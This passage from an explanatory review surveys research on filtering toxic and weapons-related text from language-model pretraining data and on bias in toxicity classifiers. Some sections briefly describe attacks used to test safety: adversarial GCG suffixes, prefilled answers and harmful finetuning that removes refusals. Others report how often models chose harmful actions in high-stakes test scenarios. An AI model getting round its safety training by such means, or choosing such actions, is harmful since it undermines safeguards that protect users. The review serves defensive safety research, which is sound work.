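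With ordinary sampling, the model that never switched did worst before post-training, which the researchers describe as consistent with *Safety Pretraining*. Switching after 20 or 60 percent worked best, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers then finetuned the models on mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training even though the problems are harmless. The model that had switched at 20 percent held up best afterwards.

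With SafeBeam, switching at the very start usually worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the warning token means. But against attacks with GCG, the automated search for harmful suffixes, SafeBeam worked better in the models that had switched at 20 or 60 percent.

The safe-only model was not trained on the refusals or explanations either, so its poor result does not show that it needed harmful text. A model trained on safe text plus refusals would have been a better comparison. The amount of safety material also varied with the starting time, although models trained on more of it were not consistently safer.

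Safe-only training may have reduced the model's knowledge. It correctly answered 6.0 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 12.7 percent for the model trained on the rewritten pages from the start. Their averages over seven benchmarks were much closer, at 36.1 and 37.2 percent. The model that switched at 60 percent did no better on TriviaQA than the safe-only one, so if the rewritten pages add knowledge, the model seems to need a lot of them.

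### Safety verdicts inside the text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, argue that training on safe text is not enough, because a model can infer harmful information from harmless facts. They showed this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. Stating that a given drug causes heart failure counts as safe, since patients need to know about side effects. Only the reverse, starting from heart failure and naming a drug that causes it, counts as harmful.

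The researchers trained small models on different versions of this world and taught them to refuse harmful questions. They then attacked each model in two ways. In one, they wrote the first word of the model's answer and let it continue. In the other, they finetuned the model on harmless data before asking it harmful questions.

| Training text | Attack by starting the answer | Attack after finetuning |
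|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing every mention of a harmful effect, including side effects, reduced the success of both attacks to nearly zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. The model with safety verdicts scored 75.0 percent on those questions.

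A small classifier adds a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage of about 100 words. An unsafe verdict also names the type of harm and is followed by an end-of-text marker, so the model learns to stop after writing something harmful. The answers used in post-training carry the same verdicts.

Rewriting did worse than deletion here, probably because the warning kept the dangerous fact in the text. But the invented world favours the argument, because each harmful statement in it can be deduced by reversing a harmless one. A model can't deduce a slur from a statement about side effects, so the result applies more to dangerous knowledge than to abusive language.

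The researchers also tested the verdicts on real text by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. This model resisted attacks better than an ordinary model and the one from *Safety Pretraining*, although the *Safety Pretraining* model had different training data and post-training. It was also better at classifying text as safe or unsafe than models whose only safety training was in post-training. The corpus's developers had already filtered it for quality and safety, so the verdicts that improved the model's classification were on mostly clean text. This is some evidence that a model can learn to recognise harm without a larger share of harmful text in its training data.

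### Training against toxic tokens

A developer can also use toxic text as an example of what not to write. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) use influence functions to find the individual tokens that make a model toxic, then train the model to avoid them. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a piece of text were given slightly more weight in training.

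The method starts with a model trained in the ordinary way and two sets of continuations, one toxic and one harmless. For each token *t* in the training text, it computes

score(*t*) = −(*g*_toxic − *g*_harmless)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*t*)

Here ∇*L*(*t*) is the gradient of the model's prediction error on the token, which measures how that error changes with the model's weights. The two *g* terms are the average gradients of the log-probability of the toxic and harmless continuations. *H* describes how sharply the error curves around the current weights, and the researchers approximate it because calculating it exactly would take far too much computation. A high score means learning to predict the token makes toxic continuations more likely relative to harmless ones.

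Starting with the documents where the top 1 percent of tokens are most concentrated, the method selects these tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2 percent of the corpus. The researchers then train a new model from scratch, using the usual training objective on most tokens but reversing it on the selected ones, so the model learns to make them less likely.

The table gives results for a model with one billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The last column is the share of story passages whose final word the model predicted correctly.

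| Method | Prompts with toxic output | Perplexity | Final words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Banned-word filter | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Toxicity filter | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO after ordinary training | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxic output far more than filtering did, but it also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers suspect that this was partly because their corpus was small, at one billion tokens. Applying the method to an already trained model reduced toxicity by a similar amount and harmed prediction much less, raising perplexity by at most 0.5 percent.

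Coalson and colleagues did not test whether the model could still identify toxic text. They conclude from its internal activity that it avoids toxic concepts altogether, but one of their experiments suggests otherwise. They found the direction in the model's activations that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones, and when they pushed the activations the opposite way along it, every prompt led to toxic output. The model had apparently learned to suppress toxicity but could still produce it, which is closer to the combination of abilities an inverse filter is meant to allow.

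### Adding good examples instead of removing bad ones

Tice and colleagues, who added stories of badly behaved AI systems to pretraining, also tried the opposite by writing documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, takes the acceptable action and explains why it rejected the harmful one. These made up about 1 percent of the training text. For another model, they used a list of keywords to remove text about AI. This took out 9.3 percent of the pretraining corpus, including many neutral articles about machine learning, and they repeated other text to replace it.

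The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The last column is for post-trained models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
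| Text about AI removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Bad examples added in the last tenth | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Good examples added in the last tenth | 6.0% | 13.8% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, and doing both worked only slightly better than adding examples alone. The researchers had written the documents to match most of the test questions, but on 1,503 questions without matching documents, the rate before post-training still fell from 40 to 6 percent. The average score on seven general benchmarks fell from 49 to 45 percent when the examples were included throughout training.

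Fiction about kind and reliable AI companions had much less effect than documents that describe the harmful option and give reasons against it, possibly because the fiction rarely dealt with the kind of choice in the test. The more successful documents are closer to the explained harmful text in *Safety Pretraining* than to a corpus with all mention of harm removed.

The claim that bad examples help is weaker because it depends on the drop from 33.5 to 20.9 percent after post-training, and there are two reasons to doubt the size of that drop.

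The test offers two options, and the researchers average over both orders. A model that always picks the first option would therefore score 50 percent regardless of its tendencies. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, which pushed its score towards 50 percent and made the other models look better by comparison. This probably explains only part of the gap. If a model picks the first option 60 percent of the time because of this preference, a true rate of 29 percent would appear as 33.5 percent.

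The model with bad examples throughout also had its own pretraining run, while the models that received them late started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered one. Bad examples made the final model worse when the compared models shared a pretraining run. They helped only in the comparison between separate runs, where chance differences could have contributed. The benefit may still be real, since bad examples might need to come early, but one run per condition is too few to tell.

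### Which results favour more raw toxic text

Only two of these experiments, the one with 4chan posts and the one with badly behaved AI systems, made a model better behaved by adding harmful text without a label or explanation. In both, the model behaved worse before any correction, so the benefit depended on what the developers did afterwards. Neither experiment compared the raw text with a labelled or explained version.

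INST comes closest to that comparison, because its labelled and unlabelled models were trained on the same toxic samples in the same proportion. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the labels made it possible to cut the rate of toxic output from 37 to 14 percent. This result supports keeping toxic text and labelling it, but gives no reason to increase its share. IF-Guide also needs some toxic text to train against, and its developers found enough in an ordinary web corpus.

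In other experiments, keeping the harmful text was unnecessary. Safety verdicts worked in the invented world after the researchers removed the harmful statements, and good examples of AI behaviour worked after they removed most other text about AI. Removal may still be the right choice for some material, such as weapons instructions, because the knowledge itself is dangerous. Insults are different because being able to recognise them is useful.

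A developer could combine labels with an inverse filter, but the two partly work against each other. When Prabhumoye and colleagues put the non-toxic label on 31 percent of all samples instead of 4 percent, toxic output with that label in the prompt fell from 25 to 14 percent in a 357-million-parameter model and from 18 to 14 percent in a larger one. The model evidently learns what "non-toxic" means from many clean examples, and an inverse filter removes the cleanest ones. A filter as mild as the one on C4 would leave plenty of clean examples, but a stricter one could make the label less effective at reducing toxic output.

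## What developers have done with toxic and dangerous text

Most developers who describe their pretraining data report removing toxic or adult text. A well-known exception is Llama 2, a family of models with downloadable weights that Meta released in 2023. Meta's reasons for keeping toxic text resemble the argument for an inverse filter.

### Llama 2 and Meta's later models

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers write that they left out some sites known for holding a lot of personal information and did no further filtering. They wanted the model to be useful for more tasks, such as classifying hate speech, and they worried that heavy scrubbing would accidentally erase some demographic groups. They also believed that a model trained on toxic text would need fewer examples to learn safe behaviour afterwards. They accepted that the base models would need substantial safety tuning before deployment.

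The claim about needing fewer examples matters most for inverse filtering, and Meta published little evidence for it. The researchers cite earlier work and write that they observed the effect, but give no figures. They report that the chat model learned quickly, and that after collecting only a few thousand written demonstrations of safe answers, they switched entirely to reinforcement learning from human preferences. Without a filtered model for comparison, this doesn't show that the toxic text helped.

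It is also unclear how much toxic text Llama 2 was trained on. Meta scored a tenth of its corpus with a version of HateBERT finetuned on ToxiGen, and about 0.2 percent of documents scored 0.5 or higher. In C4, roughly one document in ten scores above 0.5 on Perspective. Much of this difference probably comes from how the documents were scored. Meta scored each line separately and averaged the results, so a page with 10 lines of hate speech and 40 harmless ones would score about 0.2. Meta's classifier may also give low scores to ordinary swearing, because it was finetuned on statements about minority groups.

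Some of Llama 2's training text may have been filtered before Meta received it. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, mentions C4 as part of Llama 2's training data. The standard version of C4 excludes every page containing a banned word. If Meta used that version, Llama 2 is a less pure example of unfiltered training than it first appears.

The Llama 2 base models wrote toxic continuations for 21 to 26 percent of ToxiGen prompts, depending on size, compared with 22 to 23 percent for the first Llama models. Falcon, another open family, scored 14.5 percent at 7 billion parameters and 23.4 percent at 40 billion. Meta speculates that Llama 2 may have done no better than its rivals because of light filtering of its pretraining data. We can't tell from these scores whether that is right, because the models differ in many other ways.

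Meta did filter the text for its next generation of models, Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it removed websites likely to contain unsafe content, domains it ranked as harmful under its own safety standards, and known adult sites. It also counted "dirty words" to find adult sites missing from its blocklists. The description of these filters doesn't mention the earlier argument for keeping toxic text, so it is unclear whether Meta changed its mind about the benefits or decided they weren't worth the risk. These rules mostly target whole sites, so an abusive comment thread on an ordinary news site could easily get through.

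### Open corpora and models

Like Meta, Falcon's developers worried about erasing groups of people from the training data, but they still wanted to exclude pornography. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), they identified adult pages by web address alone, using a list of 4.6 million banned domains and a score based on words in the address. They avoided classifiers that read the page because these tend to remove too much text from minorities, and they avoided word lists because these also catch legal and medical pages. The filter therefore cannot detect abuse on a site with a harmless-looking address.

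The developers of InternLM2, a Chinese model, took nearly the opposite approach. In the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), they describe blocking about 13 million domains and 36,289 words, then running one classifier for pornography and another for toxicity. They argue that toxic text can worsen a model's performance and make unsafe output more likely. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), the pipelines for Qwen, Gemma and Yi also include toxicity classifiers.

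Few of these developers published tests of how their filters affected the model. *Dolma*, the corpus behind the OLMo models, is an exception. Its developers trained two small classifiers on Jigsaw's labelled comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise adult content. They scored individual sentences from Common Crawl and removed only those above a threshold.

They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on text filtered at two thresholds. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9 percent. The stricter filter usually gave better results on general tasks such as HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage. The developers still chose the looser filter, because the stricter one would have left the corpus short of its target size.

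This seems to conflict with the results of Longpre and colleagues, whose stricter filters lowered scores on question answering. One likely reason is that removing sentences leaves the rest of a document intact. The tasks also differ, and Longpre and colleagues found only small and uneven changes on common-sense questions. A threshold of 0.0004 also removes anything the classifier scores as even slightly toxic, so it may improve the quality of the corpus by discarding careless, informal writing. The Dolma experiment counts against the idea that toxicity filters always make a model less capable, but none of its tasks measured whether they make a model worse at recognising abuse.

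Dolma's Reddit portion excludes comments that received fewer than three votes, as well as 26,123 communities that Reddit had banned or where more than a tenth of posts carried an adult-content tag. HateBERT's developers, by contrast, trained their model on text from banned communities because they considered it useful for detecting abuse.

The AI company Pleias works with public-domain books and newspapers, mainly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and found that existing toxicity classifiers did very poorly on them. The texts are in several languages, contain scanning errors and express prejudice in outdated terms. *Detoxifying the Commons* describes how Pleias trained its own classifier, Celadon, on 600,000 samples that a language model had labelled for racism, sexism, religious prejudice, prejudice against disabled people, and violence. Celadon processes 100,000 samples in 5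 minutes, while the language model took 3.4 hours.

Pleias puts a generated content warning before mildly toxic text that Celadon flags and has a language model rewrite the most toxic text, which is about 1 percent of the data. It chose not to delete this text partly because deletion tends to remove text by or about marginalised groups, and partly because public-domain text is scarce. Pleias had not yet tested whether the warnings and rewrites make a model behave better.

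Toxicity filtering can play a small part in preparing a corpus, even for a much larger recent model. Beam, the company Reflection's first model with downloadable weights, has 501 billion parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection writes that automated filters removed adult content and sensitive personal data, and that filters for individual harms will come in future. Reflection does not report how much text these filters removed or how they affected the model.

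Reflection's quality filters removed far more text than its safety filter. After removing duplicates, the company had 47 trillion tokens of general English web text. Simple rules and a quality classifier then cut this to 6.7 trillion, about one seventh. How much abuse remains in such a corpus probably depends more on how the quality filters treat rude or disturbing pages than on the safety filter.

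Reflection apparently saw this risk, because it tested quality classifiers on a small set of difficult pages that included well-written documents on taboo subjects. Its own classifier had an AUC of 0.91 on this set, while FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open classifier, had 0.52, about the same as guessing. The set also included other kinds of difficult pages, so the low score isn't necessarily due to the taboo subjects.

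### Filters against dangerous knowledge

Some developers also filter pretraining text to keep a model from learning how to make weapons. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material when it built an open-weight model, according to its documentation, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Its stated aim was to remove harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology.

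In a more detailed experiment published by Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the other on text from which a classifier had removed information about these weapons. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of documents. Longpre and colleagues did not do this when they filtered for toxicity.

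They tested the models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Because guessing scores 25 percent, the researchers measure the drop relative to the part above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33 percent

The filtered model answered about three fewer questions correctly in every hundred, and the researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. The result is promising but limited, because even the unfiltered model knew little of the material. The researchers also chose the filter's threshold after comparing several on these same tests, which may make the trade-off look slightly better than it is.

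Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on synthetic documents, where a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.96, just ahead of a much smaller finetuned model at 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using the small model first and a prompted check second. The filter was meant to lower scores on the weapons questions, but models trained on the filtered text did slightly better on them than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A good score on labelled examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a filter, including a toxicity filter, will have the intended effect on the model. Chen and colleagues describe this work as an experiment and don't mention using the filter in a released version of Claude.

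Filtering is particularly appealing for open-weight models because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that would survive such training. EleutherAI's accompanying post, *Deep Ignorance*, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to be much help even if it never refuses. Their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model was about ten times as resistant to harmful finetuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining, according to Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

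Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, since small models know too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference. Their aim was to make the models bad at medicine while leaving them good at biology and everything else. They tried two methods:

- **Loss masking** leaves the medical tokens in the text, but the model gets no training on predicting them. It can still use them as context for the words that follow.
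- **Removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

On medical text, the researchers' largest model trained with token removal, at 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, within the range tested.

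Loss masking could be useful for toxic text because it lets a model read something without learning to write it. A developer could mask the insults in a forum thread and still train the model on the replies, including those that object to the abuse. IF-Guide goes further by training the model against toxic tokens. Rathi and Radford tested masking only on medicine, so it is unknown whether a model trained with masked insults would recognise abuse well.

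### Knowledge a model should lack and categories it must recognise

A weapons filter is meant to keep a model from learning about weapons, so Chen and colleagues would presumably have been pleased if their filtered model had scored 25 percent, the same as guessing. A toxicity filter can also lower a model's score on questions about the removed material, but there the lower score is a drawback. A model that did no better than guessing at identifying hate speech would be useless to a moderator and a poor chatbot.

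Toxicity is also harder to remove than dangerous knowledge. A procedure for making a nerve agent depends on specific facts that appear in few documents, and a model trained without those documents would have to infer the facts. Insults, by contrast, consist mostly of ordinary words that appear throughout the training data. Even the most strictly filtered models that Longpre and colleagues trained produced some toxic text.

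A model's ignorance is also a better safeguard against helping with weapons than against helping with abuse. A model that doesn't recognise a question about a dangerous pathogen may try to answer, but it has little information to offer. It can still repeat a coded slur it doesn't recognise, translate it or help a user write a leaflet around it.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. They contrast this with toxicity filtering, citing Longpre and colleagues, among others, as evidence that it makes correct refusals harder to train. Longpre and colleagues measured classification and never tested refusals, so their study is only indirect evidence for this claim. It is still plausible that the two cases differ. A model can recognize a medical question by its subject even if it can't answer it. Recognizing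 an insult takes more familiarity with how people use the words, because the same words can appear in a quotation, a court report or a joke between friends.

Dual-use text serves both harmful and legitimate purposes, which makes the distinction less clear. A developer who removes everything that could help someone make a biological weapon will also remove a good deal of legitimate text about biology. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, and they call it an open question how precisely a filter can target harmful information.

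Meta's recent models suggest that this limit is serious in practice. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta credits pretraining data filtering, later safety training and system-level guardrails for the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons. But the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the model a score of 88.4 percent on the biology part of WMDP, close to the 88.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the 90.1 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta concluded that without further safeguards the model would probably count as "high risk" for these weapons. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) puts the next version at 89.0 percent and in the same risk category.

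So the model still knows most of what this test covers, despite Meta's filtering. Meta doesn't describe the filter in detail, and the filter may have targeted a narrower set of documents, such as explicit instructions. The company also promotes Muse Spark for answering health questions and worked with more than 1,000 physicians on its training data. Rathi and Radford could remove medicine entirely because nobody needed their models to know it, but a company with a health product can't do that. A capable model may also be able to reconstruct some of the missing material from the science that remains. Removal therefore suits dangerous knowledge that can be separated from what users legitimately need, which excludes much of biology.

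Toxic text also has a dual-use problem, because a lot of text about hate is not hateful. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) distinguish "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss it. Topical pages include histories of riots, reporting on extremists and advice on recovering from addiction. They estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the web corpora they studied and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6 percent.

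They recommend removing the first group and keeping the second. If a model can learn to recognise abuse from text that describes and criticises it, keeping the second group would offer most of the benefit claimed for an inverse filter without the extra insults. But the groups are difficult to tell apart. For hate and violence, their HarmFormer classifier found only 44 percent of the toxic pages, and 41 percent of the pages it flagged were not toxic. Across all the categories, most of the false alarms were pages reporting someone else's hateful statements. False alarms would probably be more common on the open web, because the researchers had deliberately reduced the number of safe pages in their data, leaving fewer to flag by mistake.

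### Inverse filters in released models

None of the developers discussed here reports using an inverse toxicity filter for a released model. Meta came closest with Llama 2, but it did nothing to raise the share of toxic text. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used such a filter, since companies disclose so little. EleutherAI notes that even developers who report filtering for safety don't describe their methods, and a researcher quoted by Fortune attributes the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

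Some developers may already remove part of what an inverse filter would, for other reasons. Reflection discarded indexes and bare reference lists from its scanned documents, and tables of numbers from its code. Such text contains almost nothing that a classifier would score as toxic, so an inverse filter would probably remove it among the first. If the inverse filter on C4 helped mainly by removing such text, a developer with a modern quality filter already has most of that benefit, and an inverse filter applied afterwards would mostly remove ordinary, polite prose.

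## Whose text toxicity filters remove

Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's corpus partly because it feared that heavy filtering would erase some groups of people from the data. Toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on text by or about certain minorities, so an ordinary filter can remove harmless text along with the abuse. How often this happens depends heavily on the filter, and some of the best-known results are more about sexual words or text quality than toxicity.

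### Why harmless text gets a high score

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) draw on two earlier papers to trace many of the classifiers' errors to these comments and their labels. Dixon and colleagues (2018) studied words that name groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim", which are unusually common among the toxic examples because many toxic comments attack minorities. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) examines African American English, a variety with its own grammar, in which "he be driving" can describe a habitual action. Annotators who don't know the variety often mistake it for rudeness.

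An invented example shows how the first kind of error arises. Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 toxic comments and 9,000 harmless ones. The word "gay" appears in 50 of the toxic comments (5 percent) and 45 of the harmless ones (0.5 percent). The classifier then scores the sentence "My gay uncle runs the bakery", whose other words are equally common in both groups. A simple classifier that multiplies the evidence from each word computes the odds that the sentence is toxic as

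(1,000 / 9,000) × (5% / 0.5%) = 10/9

which is a probability of 53 percent. Without the word "gay", the probability would be 10 percent. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 therefore removes the sentence because of one word, even though nothing in it is abusive.

Perspective takes context into account, so it makes this mistake less often, but still makes it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) examined Perspective's scores for continuations written by a language model. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of all continuations but in 4.1 percent of those scoring above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32 percent to be false alarms, 34 percent toxic and the rest unclear.

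Perspective also gave higher toxicity scores to tweets in African American English. They averaged 0.36, compared with 0.26 for tweets in White-aligned English, the kind that a dialect classifier associates with white Americans. Scores were above 0.5 for 27.9 percent of the African American English tweets and 15.4 percent of the White-aligned ones. The two groups of tweets weren't matched for content, so some of the gap may come from what people were tweeting about.

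In a corpus with equal numbers of both kinds of tweet, a filter at 0.5 would reduce the share in African American English only from 50 to 46 percent, because it would keep 72.1 percent of those tweets and 84.6 percent of the others.

Whose text a filter removes also depends on its threshold. Jigsaw has tried to reduce Perspective's bias, but Welbl and colleagues note that this work focuses on the high scores that moderators use. A pretraining filter may use a much lower threshold. At 0.05, for example, it would remove a page if a single word raised its score from 0.02 to 0.08.

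### The banned-word list

The first detailed evidence about a pretraining corpus came from C4's banned-word list, a filter that uses no classifier. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the list. The list removed 8 percent of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21 percent of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion).

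The researchers found that the list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. According to a passage quoted by Machine Learning Times, documents associated with Hispanic authors were also significantly more likely to be excluded, and many of the excluded documents were not offensive.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied a dialect classifier to C4 from before and after the list was applied. The number of documents it labelled as African American English fell from 447,032 to 280,604. That 37 percent loss is almost five times the rate for C4 as a whole.

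The dialect classifier is not very accurate on web pages. It was developed on tweets. Three native speakers checked its results and found features of African American English in fewer than half of the documents. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The classifier did worse when it was more confident. The speakers agreed with it on 45 percent of documents to which it gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but on only 23 percent of those above 0.9.

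The loss of genuine African American English was probably no smaller than 37 percent and may have been greater, because the native speakers found the dialect more often in the documents that the list had removed than in those it had kept.

### What models lose when developers filter their training text

A model doesn't necessarily get worse at handling a group's language when that language makes up a smaller share of the corpus. Welbl and colleagues tested this by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after applying ordinary toxicity filters with very low Perspective thresholds. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents.

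One team used a version of C4 that had already been filtered with the banned-word list, and only 0.6 percent of its documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. In the copy that Longpre and colleagues used, about 10 percent did. The list removes only 8 percent of documents, which is too few to explain the whole gap, so the two teams probably also scored their documents differently.

The filters made the models less toxic. The share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 44 percent without a filter to 17 percent with the strictest one. But the strictest filter also made the model about as bad at predicting C4 text as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. The F1 of a toxicity classifier built on the model's internal activity also fell, from 0.78 to 0.73. Longpre and colleagues also found that filtering weakens toxicity identification.

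To compare groups, the researchers measured how much each filter raised the model's loss on text about or by them:

- **Gender.** On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412). Filtering raised it more for women.
- **Ethnicity.** The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans, with losses of 3.46 and 3.68. Filtering harmed its predictions about Hispanic Americans the most.
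- **Dialect.** The unfiltered model was already much worse at African American English tweets, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77 for White-aligned English. Filtering widened the gap.

The dialect gap was already large before filtering. A loss of 5.53 is equivalent to choosing among about 250 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 4.77 to choosing among about 120. Filtering made the problem worse, but removing the filter would not have solved it.

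An encyclopedia article about an actress is rarely abusive, so the higher loss on the Wikipedia sentences can't be explained by the model becoming worse at predicting insults against women. But the filters were extreme, and the results don't show whether a filter at 0.5 or 0.8 would have a noticeable effect.

Loss can also hide bias, as Welbl and colleagues show for a filter applied to a model's output. Suppose the filter accepts a text *x* with probability *c*(*x*), which is never less than ε, and makes the model try again after each rejection. If the model originally wrote *x* with probability *p*(*x*), it now does so with probability *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*)/*Z*, where *Z* is the average acceptance rate. Since *Z* is at most 1, the new probability is at least ε*p*(*x*). For a text of *n* tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by no more than

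−(ln ε) / *n*

With ε = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the limit is 0.046, so a filter could reject 99 of every 100 texts about actresses and hardly change the loss. A small gap in loss therefore doesn't show that a model is fair, although a large one is evidence of bias.

Xu and colleagues found larger effects with methods applied after pretraining. They tried four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic: further training on harmless comments, steering its internal activity, combining its predictions with those of a second model, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. They then tested it on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and equivalent tweets in African American English. Because the tweets came in pairs, differences in subject can't explain the results, though they might explain those of Welbl and colleagues.

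Steering multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the highest strength of the second-model method, it was almost 400 times as high. Few developers would use a setting that damages a model this badly, but the gap also grew at lower strengths and with the other methods that the researchers could test this way.

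Crowdworkers who compared continuations found that quality fell further for prompts in African American English, mainly because the models changed the subject. Similarly, Microsoft's commercial chatbot Zo could talk about Christianity but not about Islam.

None of these four methods changes the pretraining corpus, so the numbers can't be applied to pretraining filters. Further training on harmless comments is the most similar to pretraining filtering, because it also selects text by toxicity label. The experiment mainly shows that a biased classifier can pass its errors on to a model in several ways.

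### Named people and seven filters

For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that few developers had tried to limit the effect of filtering on minorities. Dolma's developers were an exception and checked their toxicity classifier on different English dialects. Stranisci and Hardmeier also sorted the approaches to harmful text into eight types, from word lists and toxicity classifiers to general references to a safety policy, and found that developers tend to disclose less in newer reports.

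The developers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, instead held events at which language researchers chose websites to include. *BLOOM* (2022) cites the loss of LGBTQ+ and African American English text from C4 as an example of the harm automated selection can do. It also warns that using Reddit links as a sign of quality favours American views, so removing the toxicity filter alone wouldn't make a corpus representative.

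Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024. They found people's names in the text, looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They divided the people into Westerners and "post-colonial" people, their term for people from former colonies or from minorities such as African Americans. Each of their five samples had about 128,000 mentions.

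| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's banned-word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, *T* = 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
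| Quality filter (pages linked from Reddit) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The paper concludes that word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically remove more mentions of women, but this is an overstatement for Perspective. The difference between 0.11 and 0.13 percent is about four mentions of Western women per sample, and mentions of post-colonial women were removed at no higher a rate than mentions of men.

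This doesn't contradict Welbl and colleagues' finding that Perspective filters affected women more. The filter removes almost nothing at a threshold of 0.8, but at 0.05 it removed most of C4. A developer who uses Perspective to remove only the most toxic text probably has little effect on which people appear in the corpus.

The other filters show clear differences between men and women, but even the banned-word list barely changes the overall balance, lowering women's share of mentions from 21.5 to 21.2 percent. The quality filters had a larger effect in the opposite direction, and the one based on pages linked from Reddit raised women's share to 24.7 percent. The choice of quality filter therefore affects women's share more than the choice of toxicity filter does, and the original web pages affect it more than either.

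The content of the removed text also explains some of the difference. The banned words that appeared most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it wasn't in the top five among Western women in the whole sample. A developer who wants to exclude pornography would want much of this text removed. But the slur list's most frequent matches included "married to", a common phrase in biographies.

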